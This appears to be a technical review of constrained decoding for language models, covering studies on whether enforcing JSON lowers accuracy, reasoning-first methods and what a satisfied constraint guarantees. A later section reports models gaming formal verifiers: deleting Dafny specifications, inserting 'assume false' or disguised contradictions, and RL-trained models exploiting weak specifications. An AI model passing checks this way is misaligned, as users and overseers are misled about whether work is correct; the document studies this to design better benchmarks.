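When the model rarely succeeds in one attempt, retrying the whole output takes a lot of compute, and the choice of method depends partly on whether the checker can test unfinished work. A tree search suits a long program whose parts the checker can test one by one. A mask with a search inside it suits planning, where the rules are exact and software can measure the distance to the goal. If the checker can test only the finished output but reports why it failed, a capable model can use that explanation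 to repair its last attempt. A weak model may get more from a search that needs only a pass or a fail.

A constrained program can run into a time or length limit, as some did under the TypeScript checker, and a retry loop can end with nothing valid to return, so any of these methods needs a fallback.

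## Whether constrained output is less accurate

Developers who enforce JSON often suspect that the model answers less accurately than it would in ordinary prose. They argue that models score lower on reasoning tasks when they answer in a structured format, and that the constraint causes the lower scores, so enforcing a format reduces accuracy.

Most of the dispute is over whether the constraint causes any loss of accuracy. People who enforce a format usually ask for it in the prompt too, and the request alone could lower accuracy. If so, removing the constraint would bring back the formatting errors and recover little accuracy. A checker that rejects good output can lower accuracy, as the TypeScript tests showed. The cause is harder to identify for JSON and similar formats, because a grammar for them can in principle allow every acceptable answer.

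### The study that started the dispute

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared models' answers in free text, under an instruction to use JSON, and in "JSON mode", a setting that model providers offer for producing JSON. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine wordings of each prompt. Another model, Claude 3 Haiku, extracted the final answer from each reply so that formatting errors would not count as wrong answers.

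The table gives results for the three models tested in JSON mode. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of four names. In DDXPlus, it chooses a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases.

| Task | Model | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
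| | LLaMA 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| | LLaMA 3 8B | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |
| | LLaMA 3 8B | 12.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning, and that stricter ones generally harm it more. They also found that restrictions can help classification, presumably because the model has fewer ways to give an answer that isn't on the list.

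Parsing errors can't explain all of the losses. Only 0.15% of LLaMA's last-letter answers in JSON failed to parse, yet its accuracy was 42 points lower than in free text.

But the results have other explanations. In JSON mode, all of GPT-3.5's replies on the last-letter task put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A model can't revise a token it has already written, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. These replies show how the model performs when it answers without reasoning first, which a schema that required "reason" to come first would have prevented.

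The wording of the instruction also made a large difference to accuracy, even without a decoding constraint. When Tam and colleagues asked for JSON without specifying the fields, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23% to 87% for Claude 3 Haiku, from 49% to 75% for GPT-3.5, and from 49% to 65% for LLaMA.

### The reply from .txt

The company .txt sells constrained generation, so it had a commercial reason to dispute these findings, but its reply, Will Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, is specific enough to check. Kurt found in the published data that the JSON-mode runs used a different prompt from the free-text runs. For LLaMA's last-letter task, the prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. Kurt also objected that JSON mode comes from fine-tuning and guarantees nothing about the output, whereas Tam and colleagues had assumed that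 it worked by masking.

Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on the same LLaMA model, with a prompt that showed the required fields and a worked example. Accuracy was 78% with a constraint and 77% without one on GSM8K, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on a task about tracking swapped objects.

For the last-letter task, Kurt also varied the prompt and the constraint separately:

| Prompt | No constraint | Constraint |
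|---|---|---|
| Free text | 65% | 68% |
| JSON | 73% | 77% |

Someone who compared free text under a constraint with JSON under none would wrongly conclude that the constraint cost five points.

This is good evidence that the original comparison was unfair, and weaker evidence that constraints improve reasoning. The test set had 150 questions, so the gain from 73% to 77% is about six answers. Kurt's schema also accepted only answers of four capital letters, which rules out some wrong answers as well as badly formatted ones.

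Kurt's reanalysis also shows that measured accuracy depends heavily on how the same recorded free-text replies are scored. A strict search pattern extracted the right answer for 35% of questions, Claude 3 Haiku for 57%, and a more flexible pattern for 61%. The strict pattern missed replies such as "e-S-S-E".

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained only to continue text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested whether instruction tuning affects how models respond to constraints. They used eleven open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and chose the best prompt separately for each model, task and decoding method. The main task, SQuAD, consists of questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage.

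| Model | Base, free | Base, JSON enforced | Tuned, free | Tuned, JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 59.6% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek | 75.9% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4% | 58.1% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0% | 38.0% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Phi-3 | – | – | 72.8% | 63.2% |

Schall and de Melo conclude that constraints often help base models and often hurt instruction-tuned models on tasks that require generating text. All six tuned models scored lower on SQuAD with constraints. But only two of the five base models gained, and the other three lost more than any tuned model, so these results don't support a general rule about base models.

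The scoring probably favoured free text. A reply counted as correct if it contained the right words anywhere, up to a limit of 64 tokens, so a model that copied out a whole sentence had a better chance than one that put a short phrase in a JSON field.

They also looked for a mechanism and found that models were less confident about the first token of the answer under the constraint. However, they examined only questions that the model had answered correctly in free text but incorrectly in JSON. Low confidence is to be expected in a sample of wrong answers, whatever caused the errors.

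The study's most useful test for this dispute kept the constraint but replaced the original prompt with the free-text prompt. The Mistral base model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 4.6%. Most tuned models changed by less than four points, though OLMo's accuracy fell from 50.6% to 17.4% and Phi-3's rose from 63.2% to 70.0%. A mask stops a model from writing in the wrong format, but the model may still need instructions in the prompt about what content the format requires.

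### Grammars that leave no room for reasoning

A proof supports one version of the argument. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do for each token. It can do more computation before answering by writing intermediate results and reading them back, but a grammar that allows only "yes" or "no" prevents this.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on what a model can solve when a problem has a finite set of possible answers and a grammar allows only those answers. The length of the output then can't grow with the length of the input, and the model can solve only problems in a class called $\mathrm{TC}^0$. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input, if each gate tests whether enough of its inputs are on.

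One example is the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one junction to another in a network of one-way streets. This problem is complete for a larger class called NL, so no model can solve it for networks of every size under such a grammar unless the two classes are the same, which few computer scientists believe. Without the constraint, some model can solve it, because for any step-by-step procedure there is a model that can carry it out by writing about one token per step.

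The remedy is to extend the grammar. If $G$ describes the allowed answers, the new grammar is

$$G_a \to R\,G$$

where $R$ is space for reasoning. Every output still ends in an answer that $G$ allows, and Banerjee and colleagues show that the model regains the power it had lost.

The theorem applies whether the format is enforced or only requested. A model that obeys an instruction to reply only "yes" or "no" writes just as few tokens as a constrained model and has the same limit. The theorem doesn't apply to a JSON schema that begins with a text field for reasoning, since that field serves as $R$. It therefore supports the argument only for formats that force the model to answer at once.

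### Varying the prompt and the decoder separately

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who had earlier compared masking with retrying, designed an experiment in *The Format Tax* (2026) to separate the loss caused by the request from the loss caused by the mask. They tested six open-weight and four closed models in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents). The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic).

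The baseline prompt described only the task. The other prompts added the grammar, two worked examples, or both, and the model used each of them with and without a mask. All four formats had a place for reasoning before the answer, so the limit in Banerjee and colleagues' theorem didn't apply. A right answer counted even if it broke the format.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three tasks, and the change in percentage points when a format was requested or enforced.

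| Model | Free text | Requested only | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
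| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Across the open-weight models, accuracy averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when a mask enforced it. Requesting the format therefore lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

Lee and colleagues also tested 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format for statistically significant effects, using the prompt with both grammar and examples. They found an effect in 39, and the request alone was enough to produce it in 36 of these. Adding the mask had a significant effect in 15 combinations and was the sole cause in only 3.

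That count shows how common each effect is but not how large. In the results for mathematics in JSON, the six open-weight models lost an average of 6.6 points when the prompt only requested JSON and 11.0 points when a mask enforced it. The mask therefore accounted for about 40% of the loss in what may be the most familiar combination of task and format. It is fair to say that the prompt causes most of the loss on average, but the mask's share isn't negligible everywhere.

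A request for JSON seems to make models worse at mathematics by leading them to cut their reasoning short or to reason differently. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured replies were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, typically by about 160 tokens. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. The pattern was almost the same with and without the mask.

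Asking for a format also made prose worse. When five models wrote essays and other texts in LaTeX without a mask, quality scores fell by 5 to 16 points out of 100. Removing the markup before grading made little difference, so the writing itself was worse.

### Closed models and the exceptions under enforcement

Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy on average when a prompt asked for a format. GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four, did lose accuracy. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the other three benefit from training on structured output or from better training in general. Current frontier models are much stronger than these small ones and probably lose even less.

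On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast scored up to 13 points higher when asked for a format. The format seems to have made them work through the clues more systematically.

Enforcement produced one severe failure, in which GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell from 88.9% in free text to about 30% in enforced XML. Its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and many contained a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. Enforced JSON did not harm the model's performance, and the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and constraint. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained the newer model for enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars.

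A mask has little effect on a reply that already fits the grammar. So either GPT-5.4 nano usually didn't follow the XML format when it wasn't enforced, or OpenAI's enforcement involves more than a mask. The failure appeared only with enforcement. Requesting the format without enforcing it lowered the model's score on the same task by 2.7 points.

Enforcing the format sometimes helped. Asking Nemotron-3-nano for mathematics in LaTeX lowered its accuracy by 24.7 points without the mask but only 4.2 with it. Lee and colleagues also cite Federico Raspanti and others (2025), who found that a grammar constraint made models better at translating sentences into formal logic. In that task, a badly formed output is a wrong answer, so preventing formatting errors directly raises accuracy.

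### Matched prompts and three kinds of constraint

Nguyen and colleagues, who proved that masking never makes a correct and properly formatted answer less likely, tested the claim on eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each comparison used the same prompt and required the same format, with the constraint on or off. They distinguish three kinds of constraint:

- A format constraint enforces the JSON structure but allows any text as the answer.
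- A validity constraint also uses what the question reveals about the answer. On the last-letter task with four names, the answer must have exactly four letters.
- A reasoning constraint controls how the model reasons, for instance by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

The table shows accuracy on the last-letter task when the model reasoned inside a JSON field (left) and when it reasoned in free text and then gave its answer in JSON (right).

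| Model | In JSON: none | Format | Format and validity | Free reasoning: none | Format | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 8.4% | 9.8% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
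| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

No constraint lowered a score. The format constraint left scores unchanged when the model already followed the format, as Qwen3-8B did, and raised them greatly when the model didn't. Many of the format failures were trivial, such as correct JSON wrapped in a Markdown code block, which Nguyen and colleagues counted as wrong.

The validity constraint gave smaller but more consistent gains of up to 17.4 points. The model had often reasoned correctly and then miscopied the result. In one case, it listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". When the constraint required four letters, it wrote "oyaa". In another, it put spaces between the letters, which ordinary software could also have removed.

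The reasoning constraint had mixed effects. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the forced opening raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. Scores varied by about 3 to 6 points between runs, so neither change is conclusive.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a constraint that contradicted the prompt. The prompt asked whether a film review was "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only other words, such as "Enjoyable" or "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. When the mask allowed the two words in the prompt, accuracy was 94.8%. The no-harm proof doesn't cover the contradictory mask, because that mask forbade the answer the prompt asked for.

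Prompts may matter even more than these tests suggest. When Llama-3-8B did the last-letter task in JSON, Tam and colleagues reported a score of 7.6% using JSON mode. With a strict constraint, Nguyen and colleagues reported 2% and Kurt reported 77%. Kurt's prompt included an example that went through the names one by one, while the prompt for the 2% result had no example.

### Why the two 2026 studies disagree about the mask

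Lee and colleagues found that a mask lowers accuracy slightly on average, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it doesn't lower accuracy and often raises it. Much of the disagreement comes from how they scored malformed replies. Lee and colleagues accepted a right answer if they could recover it from the reply, while Nguyen and colleagues counted any reply their parser couldn't read as wrong.

Lee and colleagues' own averages show how much this matters. Without a mask, 55.7% of the open-weight models' replies followed the format, and 57.3% had the right answer under lenient scoring. With a mask, the figures were 92.2% and 55.7%. Suppose that following the format and being right are independent of each other. Strict scoring would then give

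$$0.557 \times 0.573 \approx 0.32 \quad \text{without the mask}, \qquad 0.922 \times 0.557 \approx 0.51 \quad \text{with it.}$$

The same replies would show a loss of 1.6 points under one rule and a gain of about 19 under the other.

Lenient scoring also explains how a mask can lower accuracy despite the proof, which assumes strict scoring. Without a mask, some replies break the format but are still right. The mask rules out those replies, and the model may instead give a wrong answer that fits the format.

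The grammars probably contributed as well. Lee and colleagues' XML grammar did not allow `<` or `>` inside the reasoning, so a model could not write an inequality such as $x < 3$ in the usual way. On mathematics in XML, enforcement at least doubled the loss for four of the six open-weight models. JSON causes a similar problem with backslashes, which are common in mathematical notation but which JSON reserves for special characters. A different grammar or notation might avoid these conflicts with how a model usually writes.

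The right scoring rule depends on the program that receives the output. If the program can strip a code block or search the text for an answer, lenient scoring is appropriate, and a mask adds little accuracy. Strict scoring is more realistic for a program that rejects anything malformed, and there a mask improves accuracy much more.

Structured replies often score lower, especially from small open-weight models. In these studies, most of that loss remains when the decoding constraint is removed but the prompt still asks for structured output, so by either rule the constraint is not the main cause.

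### Doubts about whether format matters at all

A more radical position is that even asking for a format usually does no harm. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Yuan and others that used causal inference and found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. It suggests that confounding may explain earlier reports of harm.

Confounding is a problem in this field, as with the prompt that mentioned an undescribed tool. But it explains Lee and colleagues' results less convincingly, because they asked the same models the same questions and varied the format prompt in three ways. Counting scenarios with no detectable effect can also mislead, because a small test can miss a moderate effect. Lee and colleagues found significant effects in 41 of 48 comparisons on mathematics, which had 500 questions, but in only 7 of 48 on science, which had 198. Yet Qwen3-32B still lost an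 average of about six points on science without a mask and seven with one.

The title of *Capacity, Not Format* attributes the loss of accuracy to the models' capacity, and some of Nguyen and colleagues' results fit that idea. With all constraints on, Qwen3-1.7B did 55 points worse on last letters when it reasoned inside JSON than when it reasoned freely, while Qwen3.5-27B did only about 2 points worse. But model size can't be the whole explanation, and training seems to matter at least as much. Llama3-8B lost 69 points in the same comparison, whereas Qwen3-8B, which is about as large, gained 3. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B lost almost as much as Qwen3-8B.

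### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If accuracy drops because the model is reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating the two should help. The simplest way is to put a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema. This prevents the mistake GPT-3.5 made in JSON mode, but the model still has to reason inside the format. Schall and de Melo added such a field to their reading task, and all eleven models did worse. Mistral's tuned model fell from 73.7% to 37.3%. The task needs little reasoning, and if the 64-token limit still applied, an explanation would have left little room for the answer.

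A more thorough method uses two passes. The model first answers in free text, from a prompt that doesn't mention a format. It is then given its own answer to convert to the required format. The table shows Lee and colleagues' results for JSON when the prompt included the grammar and examples and a mask enforced the format. The figures are changes from free text in percentage points.

| Model | Maths, one pass | Maths, two passes | Science, one pass | Science, two passes | Logic, one pass | Logic, two passes |
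|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −9.8 | +1.0 | −6.1 | +3.0 | −7.6 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −16.7 | −2.0 | −12.3 | +4.9 | −11.9 | +4.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −5.6 | +3.2 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +4.1 | +4.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −10.0 | +0.2 | −12.0 | +1.2 | −3.9 | +2.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −21.9 | +0.2 | +9.9 | +3.9 | −6.6 | +2.2 |
| Nemotron-3-nano | 0.0 | +2.8 | −21.0 | −9.4 | +6.5 | +8.1 |

The mask was on during the second pass, so these results also show that enforcement does little harm once the model has finished reasoning. Several scores are higher than in free text, though conversion alone shouldn't raise them. The second pass may have given the model another chance to settle on an answer, or made the answer easier to extract.

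Across all four formats, two passes did significantly better than one pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and did worse in 2. But when Qwen3-8B converted its logic answers into LaTeX and the prompt showed the grammar without examples, it scored 36 points below free text.

Tam and colleagues found that having a model answer in free text and then convert its answer to the required format in a second pass gave nearly the same accuracy as free text alone for most of their models. LLaMA did slightly worse because it occasionally made mistakes in the conversion.

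Draft-conditioned constrained decoding, which Avinash Reddy and others proposed in 2026, follows the same principle. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the model writes an unconstrained draft and then produces the constrained output with the draft in its context. Reddy and others attribute the harm to the mask repeatedly pushing the model away from its own probabilities. A draft presumably reduces this push and keeps the allowed mass closer to one, because a model with its answer in context already gives most of its probability to tokens that state it. Reddy and others attribute more of the harm to the mask than Lee and colleagues do, but both accounts lead to the same remedy.

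Another approach, CRANE, alternates between free reasoning and constrained output in a single pass, applying the constraint only to the answer. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, the task is to write a formula for the price of hiring a vehicle when some hours are free and the first paid hour has its own rate. When constrained from the start, the model wrote a valid formula that gave the wrong price. When it reasoned freely with no constraint, its formula was nearly right but had a syntax error. With CRANE, it wrote a valid and correct formula. On two benchmarks of symbolic reasoning, CRANE improved accuracy by up to 10 points over the alternatives.

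Nguyen and colleagues tested a version in which the model reasons freely until it tries to end its text or reaches a limit, which was 600 tokens for most tasks. The constraint then takes over and the model writes its answer in JSON. On GSM8K with format and validity constraints, this matched or beat both reasoning inside JSON and the two-pass method for all nine models tested:

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Two passes | Constraint on the answer only |
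|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.8% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 86.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 92.6% | 93.9% |

On last letters, neither this method nor two passes was consistently better than the other.

Models that reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying can separate reasoning from formatting without special software. In Lee and colleagues' tests, turning this reasoning on significantly improved structured output in 43 of 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, a larger gain than from generating the output in two passes. But it made the output worse in 11 comparisons, mostly on logic puzzles, and did not restore the quality of prose written in LaTeX.

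Using two passes requires a second model call and roughly doubles the number of tokens. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, switching the constraint on for the answer added fewer than 15 tokens per reply, and the software had to compute masks only for those last few tokens. This is usually the more efficient choice for a developer who can control the decoder. If a provider can only constrain the whole reply, a second call may be the only way to let a model without a scratchpad reason freely first.

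## What a satisfied constraint does and does not guarantee

A decoding constraint guarantees that the output has the property the checker tests, provided that the checker is sound and the model finishes its output. The model finishes when it generates the end-of-text token rather than running into a limit. The checker does not need to be complete, because an incomplete checker can make the output worse but not invalid.

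Both conditions can fail in practice, and with the TypeScript checker, the more common failure was that generation didn't finish. Biagiola and colleagues found that with the checker on and the temperature at 1, 12.4% of Gemma 2 2B's runs on MBPP hit a time or token limit. Excluding such runs, they report that only 0.69% of constrained programs were invalid, but this figure also seems to exclude runs in which the checker crashed.

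### Outputs that never finish

OpenAI attaches a "finish reason" to each reply, and its guarantee applies only if the finish reason shows that nothing interrupted the reply. Software should check it even when the text looks valid. JSON that stops early has an unclosed bracket, so any parser will reject it. But if a model writing the TOML line `port = 8080` stops at `port = 80`, the file is still valid and the port is wrong.

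Endless repetition is harder to prevent. A JSON string can contain almost any text, so when a model starts repeating a phrase inside one, the output remains a viable prefix and the checker doesn't intervene. The mask allows the closing quotation mark at every step but doesn't force it. If that token has a probability of 0.001 at each step, greedy decoding would never close the string, and sampling would leave it open after 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 37%.

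White space between symbols causes the same problem. Microsoft's *JSON mode*, a guide to a setting that produces JSON without enforcing a schema, tells developers to include the word "JSON" in the conversation. It cites OpenAI's warning that the model may otherwise write white space until it reaches the limit. Li and colleagues, who built the sLua code generator for a video game, note that the Outlines library also had this fault and now allows only a single space. That fix doesn't stop other kinds of repetition. Limiting the length of each string would end the repetition inside it, but the record could be valid and still full of repeated text.

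Li and colleagues prove that every game script the sLua generator completes will run without errors and come to an end. Loops stop after 100 iterations, functions can't call themselves, and the game's own functions handle missing objects. But nothing guarantees that the model will finish writing the script. In their tests, every failure of the constrained method was a run that passed 1,500 tokens, usually because the model was repeating itself.

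In one of these failures, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder tried to start a comment with two slashes, although sLua doesn't allow comments and the prompt included this rule. The checker accepted the first slash as a division sign and blocked the second. The model then tried two hyphens, which start a comment in ordinary Lua, and the checker accepted the first as a minus sign and blocked the second. From there the model wrote an endless but legal sum, adding and subtracting the same few terms.

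### Valid outputs with wrong content

In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a user asks for last May's orders that the shop fulfilled but did not deliver on time. The model must reply with a database query, and the schema lists the permitted columns and comparison operators. An order is late if its delivery date is after its expected date, so the query needs `>`. If the model writes `<` instead, the query still fits the schema but returns the orders that arrived early. OpenAI acknowledges that the model can still make mistakes inside the values, and recommends adding examples to the prompt or splitting the task into simpler parts.

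Ray calls this outcome "wrong answer, valid schema" and considers it the main worry for small models. It can be very common. In the last-letter tests by Nguyen and colleagues, only 2% of Llama3-8B's answers were right when it reasoned inside enforced JSON. A program that receives a malformed record will usually report an error, but it will process a well-formed record with false contents as normal.

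A schema can cause false values. If a field is required and the source text doesn't contain the information, the model still has to write something. OpenAI's example for extracting tasks from meeting notes lets the due date and the owner be `null`, which gives the model a truthful way to fill those fields. A fixed list of answers likewise needs an option such as "other" if the true answer might not be on the list.

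A guarantee against crashes does not make a program good. Li and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade sets of game scripts on code quality and on how well each script matched its own description. Of 80 sets from the constrained Qwen model, 33 scored 90 or more out of 100. Unconstrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that level on 38 of 80, although it was grading its own work. Both models could retry after an error.

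### Passing a verifier without proving anything

Verified programming offers the strongest guarantee of this kind because it can check what a program computes. In Dafny, a specification uses `requires` statements to describe a function's input and `ensures` statements to describe its result. A proof shows only that the function meets this specification, which may itself be incomplete or wrong.

A model that can edit the whole file has two easy ways to pass. It can delete or weaken an `ensures` statement so there is less to prove, or it can tell the verifier to accept something without proof. The extreme case is `assume false`. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Dafny will accept whatever comes after it. The annotation `{:verify false}` switches the verifier off for part of a program, and the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof in Lean, another proof language.

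*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach et al., 2024) tests whether a model can fill in a program's missing hints. An attempt succeeds only if the program verifies, every `requires` and `ensures` statement is still there, and the file contains neither `assume false` nor `{:verify false}`. These conditions stop a model from passing by deleting the specification or bypassing verification. Dafny could verify 26.9% of the programs without any hints, so a model could reach that score without contributing anything.

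The ban on particular statements has the same weakness as a ban on particular words. A model can evade a search for the exact text `assume false` by writing `assume` with another contradiction, such as `1 == 2`. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, saw models exploit `assume` in this way. Their benchmark has 77 textbook algorithms, each with matching specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. When a program verifies, a language model judges whether it implements the requested algorithm.

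The table shows how many of the 77 problems each model solved according to the verifier, and how many remained after the judge's review. The two proprietary models each had one try, with up to 8 rounds of repair for Codex and up to 15 for Gemini. The open-weight models had ten tries with 15 rounds each.

| Model | Dafny: verified | Dafny: after review | Verus: verified | Verus: after review | Lean: verified | Lean: after review |
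|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 38 | 33 | 11 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 43 | 31 | 20 | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34 | 22 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 11 |
| Devstral-2-123B | 26 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 27 | 26 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The judge rejected more than a quarter of Gemini's verified Dafny programs and half of Codex's verified Lean programs, but only one of Qwen3-Next's 27 verified Dafny programs. These rates vary too much to give a general one.

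These rejections also aren't all cases of cheating. Some programs gave correct results but used a simpler algorithm than the task named, such as a structure for tracking groups of items without the shortcut that makes it fast. A specification for sorting doesn't distinguish slow methods from fast ones, and a user who cares about speed has to say so. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how often models cheated, assuming the judge caught every case.

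### Specifications that ask for too little

Keeping the specification fixed prevents tampering, but the specification may still be too weak. Suppose a sorting function only has to return a list in ascending order. A function that always returns the list 1, 2, 3 satisfies this, so the specification must also require the result to contain the same items as the input. Zhao and colleagues checked some of their hardest specifications by removing one clause at a time and showing that unwanted behaviour then became possible. This shows that each clause is necessary, but not that the clauses together are sufficient. Zhao and colleagues also cite a finding by the company Harmonic that 10% of the specifications in Verina, an earlier benchmark, contained errors.

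Rewarding a model for passing during training makes the problem worse, because the model will find the weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. A program earned 1 point if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing if it changed the specification or used a banned statement. The average reward on separate test problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

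Tan then looked at the model's programs for five of the test problems. One problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be zero or more, so the model wrote a useless program that returns 0. Another required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function that the prompt already defined, so the model called it. That program gives the right answer, but the model didn't have to work anything out. Five problems are too few to tell how much of the reward came from programs like these.

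Both programs passed the check for tampering, so neither broke the rules. Tan describes the cause as a gap between the given specification and the intended one. The hidden lemma check in VerMCTS guards against a similar gap. In Taboo, constrained models often revealed the target word, and adding it to the ban list would guard against this.

To narrow the gap, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the description, and on how much of the solution it gave away. Only 1,149 passed the filter. The same training was far less effective on these tasks. The average test reward peaked at 0.247 and had dropped to 0.097 by the end.

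In a further run, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, could read the verifier's errors and try up to four times, and it now lost half a point for tampering. The share of test problems it verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. A penalty like this can discourage tampering, but only better specifications can stop a model from satisfying weak ones.

### Why the prompt still matters

A mask doesn't indicate which of the allowed options the developer wants. If the prompt doesn't either, the model may have to choose among tokens to which it gives low probability. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, give the example of a model that would most likely write "great" or "huge", but the grammar allows neither. Of the allowed words, "real" has a slightly higher probability than the others, and the model goes on to write "real disaster" when the correct phrase was "major success".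 They say the damage is worst when the prompt is vague or the model is poor at following instructions.

The Mistral base model in Schall and de Melo's reading test was an extreme case. It got few answers right when the prompt no longer mentioned the JSON that the mask enforced. The endless white space in JSON mode probably has the same cause. Nothing in the prompt leads the model to start a JSON object, and white space is the only other output the mask allows.

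Even with its strict checker, the sLua generator relied on a detailed prompt, in which Li and colleagues described the language's rules and included 14 handwritten example scripts.

OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, says that developers no longer need strongly worded prompts to get consistent formatting. That is true of the format, but the guide also recommends clear names for the keys in a schema, and titles and descriptions for the important ones. Key names become part of the text that the model is continuing, so a schema can carry instructions as well as restrictions. For example, `"price_in_euros":` indicates what the model should write next, while `"field_3":` gives almost no indication. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) investigates this effect, which it describes as largely overlooked.

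### Training the model to fit the rule

If a model already prefers outputs that obey the rule, a mask has less to block and is less likely to force the model into an odd choice. Fine-tuning can bring the model's preferences closer to the rule, as it did for the TypeScript checker.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning, without a mask, to train a model to write JSON that fits a given schema. They collected about 40,000 schemas, had the model write several outputs for each task, and checked every output with ordinary software. The reward was the proportion of the output that was correct, because one missing comma makes a whole file invalid and the model would have learned little from a simple pass or fail. When the software found a syntax error, it split the text there and checked the rest.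 The model also learned to write short comments about the structure as it went, which the software ignored when checking.

The test included instructions that appeared only in a field's description, and strings with special characters that the model had to copy exactly.

| Model | Before training | Trained on examples | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
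| Llama-3.2 3B | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |

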